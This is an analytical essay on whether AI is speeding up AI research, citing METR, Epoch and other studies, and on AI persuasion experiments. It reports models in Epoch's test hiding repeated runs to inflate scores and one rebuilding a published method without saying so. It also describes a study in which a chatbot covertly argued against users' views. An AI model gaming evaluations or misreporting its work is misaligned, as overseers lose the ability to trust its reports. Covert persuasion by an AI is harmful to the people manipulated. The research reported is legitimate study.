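In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete tasks without help. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Handing over only the work that agents do well would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved, while delegating more ambitious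 work would make the figures understate their improvement.

Success also varied between engineering tasks. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded alone at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but at only 25% of attempts to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. So AI's weaknesses aren't confined to ideas and judgement, and to become an Automated Coder, AI would have to overcome some that are unrelated to research taste.

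METR's measure of task length, the length at which a model succeeds half the time, has also risen quickly. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) traces it from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But if a project consists of five such tasks in a row and any failure ruins it, an agent will complete only about 3% of projects (0.5^5) unless somebody steps in.

### Deep and shallow improvements

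The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Each record builds on earlier ones, so the list of records shows who contributed what. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses the speedrun to separate deep improvements from shallow ones.

One of the deep improvements is Muon, an optimiser that people invented in October 2024. With an ordinary optimiser, a few directions can dominate each adjustment to the model. Muon evens out the adjustment so that neglected directions count too, and it needs little compute to do so, just a handful of matrix multiplications. It cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Four later improvements are tagged as made with help from "AI systems".

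The essay also describes TTT-Discover, an AI method that improved a low-level program used in the protein-folding model AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better", which is a good description of a shallow improvement.

Ten shallow improvements that each cut training time by 2.5% would together cut it by about 22% (1 − 0.975^10), slightly more than Muon did. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several contests of this kind in which agents have beaten people, including an automated search through settings for the speedrun. But tuning a design tends to yield smaller and smaller gains until someone has another idea like Muon.

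### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can have such an idea. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

When a model is trained on pass-or-fail scores, a program with a single typo scores zero, just as nonsense does, even though the computer usually returns an error message explaining what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents SDPO, a way to learn from those messages without a stronger model as teacher. The model rereads its failed attempt alongside the message and works out what it should have written. Training then makes it more likely to write that on the first try, without the message.

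Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong existing method. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and over the same amount of time it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to improve on the existing method.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely. If luck alone typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (checkpoints are saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own.

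Epoch then tried two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of all by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO, gave up after several disappointing experiments and submitted a method whose main new idea contributed little. Neither matched the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. A shortage of ideas can't be the whole problem if models that know the method still can't make it work as well as its inventors did.

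The test sets a high bar, because SDPO is a published success that most good researchers with the same chips and instructions probably wouldn't have matched either. Fable 5's result may also understate the best Anthropic can do, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities at frontier AI R&D, as Kirgis and colleagues mention. The test covers only one technique, but Owen and Bye plan to repeat it with others. They say that recent models already score far better than models would have a year earlier.

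### From a question to a paper

Kirgis and colleagues tested a whole project instead of one invention. They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, and how to warn their users when new data has drifted too far from the old. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of AI use, chips for experiments and access to the open web. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would any conference submission.

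In the early stages, the researchers were impressed by the agents' reading of earlier work and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents also overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software around them, which people had to fix. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

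The agents then began to make bad choices. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The one working on tables tried six approaches in quick experiments on small or artificial datasets, and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then decided that the kind of warning signal it was looking for didn't exist, and wrote a paper saying so. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent never changed course, though about 110 hours remained before the original deadline.

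Another agent reviewed each draft, seeing only the finished document, and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the human graders, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that reviewed their early drafts favorably. Each finished with more than half of its AI budget unspent.

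The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The graders found the writing dense and hard to follow, even after the team had asked the agents to make it more readable. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. The failures therefore aren't specific to one company's model or software.

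Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them, whereas Epoch's models hid their repeated runs. The difference might be due to the tasks, since Epoch's models had to raise a number and Kirgis's had to write something that would convince a reader, but the two tests also used mostly different models.

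Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But bias can't explain an overlong paper or an exploration phase that ended 37 hours early, and the team has published the reviews so that others can check them.

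AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. In 2025, a paper by AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana, was good enough for a conference workshop. Another system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of a leading conference on language processing, with some human help preparing it. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, twenty submissions would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9^20).

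### Research taste

METR tested research taste more directly in November, when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one task models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers routinely design tests of AI, so the models' failure at that task is hard to dismiss as artificial.

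AI has similar gaps in other professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. Many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues describe, such as stopping early, forgetting instructions and misjudging the time left, would also ruin a business plan or a political campaign. An AI that overcame these faults in research would probably get better at business planning and political campaigning too, so AI is less likely to become superhuman at AI research long before it gains other powerful capabilities.

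Kirgis and colleagues disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor judgement, and others a tendency to get locked into an early belief. How soon developers can fix the problem depends on the cause. If agents only get stuck, a program that periodically forces them to start afresh might be enough, but it would not help an agent that has no better idea to try. The agents could already hand a problem to a copy of themselves with no memory of the failed attempts, but they rarely used this to start over. When the team asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the software to prevent the failures seen in trial runs, it made the same kind of mistake, basing sweeping changes on a single example.

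The AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human experts found most damning, such as hand-picked examples, but they mixed these with minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints alike. If AI is better at judging research than doing it, developers could use its judgements as a training score to teach a model research taste without waiting for large experiments. However, both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. A proper test would include some excellent papers and check whether the AI reviewers could identify them.

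### Amdahl's law

If AI can do most of AI research but not all of it, the remainder limits how fast the whole can go. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*) for the part AI can't speed up, plus *p*/*s* for the part it can. The overall speedup is therefore

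speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80 days' worth of work in a 100-day project 30 times faster, those 80 days shrink to 2.7. The other 20 days remain, so the project takes 22.7 days, or 4.4 times as fast as before.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if AI is 30 times faster | Overall speedup if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 5 |
| 95% | 12.2 | 20 |
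| 99% | 23.3 | 100 |

Raising the share of research work that AI can do from 80% to 95% nearly triples the speedup, whereas making AI infinitely fast at the original 80% barely increases it. The tasks at the bottom of Epoch's list therefore matter more than the average rating.

The time people spend checking AI's work also limits the speedup. If a person needs a quarter as long to check a result as to produce it, then *s* can't exceed 4 however fast the AI is, and if AI can do 80% of the work, the overall speedup drops from 4.4 to 2.5. Checking takes even longer when models hide their failed runs, as Epoch's did, because somebody has to check everything.

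Steve Newman, who later worked on Kirgis and colleagues' study, used Amdahl's law to criticise the scenario *AI 2027*, in which algorithmic progress becomes fifty times as fast by September 2027. That speedup is impossible if more than 2% of the work stays at its old speed, even if everything else becomes instant. Newman doubted that so many different activities would all speed up so much so soon.

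Lifland and colleagues replied that their scenario's milestones already include the slowest step. By their definition, a Superhuman AI Researcher must be worth choosing even with no human researchers working alongside it. An AI that still needed people for 5% of the research wouldn't qualify, because a company without those people would get stuck.

This definition answers the objection that a superhuman researcher would speed up research only slightly, but it doesn't show that one will arrive by 2027. An AI qualifies only once it has mastered the tasks people find hardest to hand over. On the evidence of 2026, those are likely to be choosing research directions and recognising failure, so rapid gains at monitoring training runs are little help in predicting when an AI will qualify. Experiments would also still take time to run, so a limited supply of chips could slow even a team made up entirely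 of AI.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a view close to Newman's. They expect more bottlenecks to appear as AI removes the present ones, since nobody knew how important good training exercises would be until they proved useful. They make an exception for efficiency, where progress is easy to verify and companies already use agents productively. Faster, cheaper models could therefore arrive well before AI can take over the search for new kinds of model.

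Amdahl's law also assumes that the work stays the same, and AI might change it. Suppose a team usually has to try four approaches, at ten days each, to find one that works. An AI that picked the right approach first would save thirty days, including the time spent waiting for chips during the failed attempts, without doing any step faster. Some steps might also disappear. Epoch AI suggests that AIs doing research may not need to write memos for one another if they have other ways to communicate.

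The law can't be used to infer which tasks AI has mastered from how much research has sped up overall. Research would go twice as fast if AI did half of the work instantly, or if it made every task twice as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, is compatible with either.

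## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's estimate for Anthropic is the best outside evidence on this question, but it is easy to misread because "speedup" can mean two different things. One is the pace of progress, which is how fast the capabilities of the best models are rising compared with an earlier period. The other is labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a test for labour uplift. If the uplift is 4, a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

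AI usually speeds up research progress by less than it speeds up the staff's work, because research also needs chips, and working faster doesn't provide more of them.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR had scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

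In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

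### The index behind the estimate

No single test can track several years of progress, because new models get nearly full marks on old tests and old models get nearly zero on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by using the scores of many models on many tests to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each test is. It expects a model of capability *C* to score

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

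on a test of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the test's difficulty scores 73%, and one 30 points above it scores 95%. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable numbers, provided that other models took both tests.

Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI. It includes more coding, more multi-step tasks that use tools, and less mathematics, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR found that AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The newer rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an older rate of about 15.

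The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to build the scale. The scores alone don't determine how much improvement a point represents. If the newest tests are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, recent models have improved less than their scores suggest. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

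Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that training compute had not simply started growing faster. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It called this a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

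The obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic hired more people. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

A pace of 1.9 times the historical rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that increase is about 0.7, which gives a pace of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues also estimate that AI has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. This was well above what some informed outsiders expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Six weeks before the METR assessment, Anthropic published its own estimate of at least 1.5.

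### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers about ten times faster. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate the two sources of better models, which are training compute and algorithms that get more out of each chip. Capability depends on the product of the two, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to supply half of progress, and AI has doubled the overall pace while training compute keeps growing at the old rate. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast as before, because they supply their original half plus all of the increase. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra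 uses a range of two to three times.

The second step separates the two inputs to algorithmic progress, researchers' labour and the chips they need to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. In the standard formula for this (a Cobb–Douglas function), the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. With no extra chips, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery and nine times as fast to triple it, which gives an uplift of four to nine.

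The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Since Anthropic had already been moving faster for months, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, but says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

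Cotra stresses that this is like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is a bigger gain than a team of ten would bring, because ten people on one project never produce ten times as much as one. Anthropic probably couldn't have matched it by hiring any number of people.

Small errors in estimating the pace change the answer a lot. The table applies the first two steps to several estimates of the pace, assuming that training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

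| Pace of progress | Required speedup in algorithmic progress | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by a pace from 1.3 to 3, so the required uplift could be from under 3 to 25.

The answer also depends on how easily extra labour can substitute for scarce chips. The Cobb–Douglas formula implies an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so tripling algorithmic progress on the same chips would take 9 times as much labour. With the value of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing, it would take about 26 times as much. Hardly anyone believes that AI was helping that much in October 2026. So if METR is right about the pace and its cause, labour probably replaces chips more easily in AI research than it replaces machines in a factory.

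Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, had reached a much lower figure in the summer, guessing that overall progress would double at an uplift of about 3.5, though others at METR disagreed. On Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 3.5 would raise the overall pace to only about 1.4 times, so Kwa must think that researchers' labour matters more than Cotra does, or that chips matter less. Nobody has measured the importance of labour and chips well enough to choose between the two estimates.

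### What researchers say about themselves

Anthropic's staff gave an even higher figure than Cotra's. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster the company's most capable internal model made them at their work. The average in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools in the trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to 2026. But people may still be bad at judging how long the work would have taken without AI.

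The self-reports have climbed quickly since then. In November 2025, Anthropic's heaviest users of AI reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, though contributors to a LessWrong thread by wunan doubted these figures because of the trial. In April 2026, the reported uplift from Claude Mythos Preview was 4x, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely to be a true labour uplift. That spring, Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

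Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents said that AI had made them three times as *fast* but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as *valuable*. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time that one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but the extra nine may add little value. In the same month, METR criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

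The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. The staff were describing their own work and may have been thinking mostly of the tasks for which they use AI. Cotra's estimate also has a margin of error wide enough that many other poll results would have agreed with it.

### Code, experiments and agent hours

Companies also measure their researchers' output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware lists other figures from the company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, and in May it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made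 the code run about three times as fast as the original in May 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast.

Kwa argues that the code count matters even though it is inflated. If a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than double researchers' output. That conclusion doesn't follow if the newer code is wordier or less useful.

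There is some outside evidence that AI is speeding up engineering. Epoch AI examined the public code behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days.

Counts of AI agents' work can be a misleading measure of research progress. In August, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent work for every workday of a human researcher. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this only means that agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours per eight-hour human day. Three agents that spend a whole workday on failed approaches still add three workdays to the count. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise by less than its counts of code and experiments, because research has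 many possible bottlenecks.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) uses OpenAI's November data to argue against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's best model is not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too. Agent use at OpenAI has grown about tenfold since July and code per person has risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off.

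This is a problem for anyone who expects research output to track agent use. It is less of a problem for METR's estimate, because a lab short of chips can run better experiments without running more of them. We can't tell from the number of experiments OpenAI runs whether they have improved.

### Other explanations for the trend

The evidence for acceleration is weaker if we count only Anthropic's public models. Their scores could reflect a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with little change in the rate of progress before or after. That matters because a one-time jump, perhaps from training a much larger model, wouldn't keep adding another 14 points or so every year, as a steeper trend would.

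Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models make a single jump much less plausible. Mowshowitz reports that newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a moderately steeper trend, 1.6 to 1.7 times the old slope, also fits quite well. On that view, the pace was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

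The blogger nostalgebraist offered a more serious rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to learn to think at length before they answer. Nobody credited coding agents, because they barely worked then. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

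Anthropic's models did not start improving faster in 2024. Their rate of improvement doubled in late 2025, and the change looks much like OpenAI's earlier one. If reasoning models had doubled the industry's pace and the use of AI in research had then doubled it again, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. But each company's pace has doubled only once, so Anthropic may have got the benefits of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

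This fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. It also helps explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, because OpenAI had already sped up before METR's baseline ended. The disagreement is about October 2026, by which time METR thinks AI had become the main cause. A better training method could keep progress fast for a year or more without any help from AI, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its view.

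Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check.

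Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. According to Brinsa, METR also read an unpublished version, which put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. Anthropic had said nothing false, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats AI as having dramatically accelerated progress once the speedup reaches 2.

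### Fast progress with agents that lack judgement

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote bad papers, which is surprising if AI has sped up research this much. Part of the explanation is that the index and the papers involve different kinds of task. AECI rises when models pass more tests with clear answers, so it could rise twice as fast while research taste improved at its old rate, or not at all.

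People also supply the judgement that the agents lack. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Suppose one idea in ten works, and each takes half a day to think up and assess and two days to implement. Each success then takes 25 days of work. If AI cuts implementation to a tenth of a day, each success takes six days, and the researcher is about four times as productive even if the AI supplies none of the judgement.

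The same example shows why an uplift of ten is hard to reach through faster implementation alone. Even if AI implemented every idea instantly, the thinking would still take five days per success, which limits the uplift to five. To reach ten, AI would also have to halve the thinking time or improve the choice of ideas. Perhaps Anthropic's unreleased models can do that. The agents in the open-ended tests ran on older models, with a few thousand dollars each and nobody to correct them. By contrast, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users were running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day by November. If the unreleased models can't improve the thinking in these ways, an uplift of three to six fits better with what agents have shown they can do. That would still be enough to have multiplied the pace of progress by 1.4 to 1.7.

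Uplift, however large, measures what people and AI do together, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher has to do the work without people. An engineer with a modern compiler, which translates readable code into instructions for a chip, may be a hundred times as productive as one who writes the instructions by hand, but the engineer still has to design the software.

The share of research that AI leads is a better guide to whether it could do research without people. In autumn 2026, Anthropic shared a graph of the percentage of its R&D tasks at each level of automation. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extended the trend and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. That would mean people were still leading it when METR made its assessment, though staff described early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of model training.

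METR's findings are more informative about how AI research skill could lead to other capabilities. If AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its old rate, a skill that was two years of general progress away will arrive in about 14 months, even if AI hasn't become a superhuman researcher by then. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But a skill will arrive sooner only to the extent that it depends on the kind of progress AECI measures, and AECI doesn't test whether a model can change a voter's mind.

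## Could superhuman persuasion come before superhuman AI research?

Persuasion is the best-known candidate for a powerful skill that AI might master before AI research. In October 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would surpass people at persuasion long before it did so in general intelligence, in a post that the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" but didn't say what they were, as Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* pointed out. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an AI deliberately taking over.

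Altman compared persuasion with general intelligence, which is a later milestone than superhuman AI research. If AI overtook people at research, then at persuasion, and only much later at everything else, his prediction would still be correct. It conflicts with a research-first order only if persuasion also comes before the Superhuman AI Researcher.

The answer depends on what the AI has to achieve by persuading people. The table separates four levels, from the easiest to the hardest.

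| Level | What the AI has to do | How AI compares with experts in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Change a stranger's mind | Better, at least in text |
| A population | Shift opinion among people who are busy with other things | No sign that it beats a good campaign |
| A long manipulation | Steer particular people for weeks or months while keeping its story consistent | Unknown outside games |
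| Political power | Turn influence into control of offices, money or laws | Unknown |

### Reasons to expect it early or late

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so developers have a huge number of conversations to learn from. But few include an attempt to change somebody's mind, and hardly any record whether it worked. Transcripts labelled with each person's change of opinion could help train persuasion models, which is partly why Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released only 24 of the nearly 19,000 conversations they describe in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

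A developer could produce such records cheaply by surveying people before and after each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, and at that rate a 14-minute conversation costs about £2.80.

The gap between experts and ordinary people is also smaller in persuasion than in AI research. In the same experiments, ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, and elite debaters by 8.3. An AI that is more persuasive than the average person therefore doesn't need to improve much more to pass the experts.

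Outside an experiment, persuasion gets much harder. Many people avoid politics and already hold firm views on the questions that decide elections. They also care who is speaking, so an AI that argues better than a stranger may still persuade them less than a friend or family doctor would. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to check identities more strictly as AI improves, which could stop an AI from reaching its targets. People might also dismiss arguments they know come from a machine, but so far, labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

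### Winning one conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four persuasion experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were ordinary commercial models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to persuade by providing information.

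The human experts were skilled and had plenty of help. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Another group had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

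| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best individual in the first two experiments, a coached debater, shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

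Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters held the AI to a debater's length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

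It would be inconsistent to ignore speed in persuasion, even if speed is AI's only advantage, because forecasters count it when they judge AI research. An Automated Coder, for example, qualifies by how much coding it gets done, whatever its method. However, the experiments tested only text, and speed would probably help less in a spoken conversation, where listeners can't skim.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large as the canvassers', though each participant had only £1 to give.

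Most of these effects faded. When 2,782 participants from the first three experiments answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. In a repeat of the donation test after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

The models beat the experts using only written instructions, so developers could probably make them more persuasive. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg's group in which extra training made models more persuasive and more capable models tended to persuade better. In their own test of a single conversation, DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations (a unit based on how much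 people's answers vary) and Claude Sonnet 5 moved it by 0.82, nearly 50% more. The two models differ in too many ways to show how much size contributes.

### Moving a population

Even a very persuasive AI has to get people to talk to it. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly changed the chatbot for a randomly chosen group. For the next eight weeks, that group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The others kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

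The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a UBI of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift is within the margin of error, though the campaign had a small, detectable effect on a broader measure of support.

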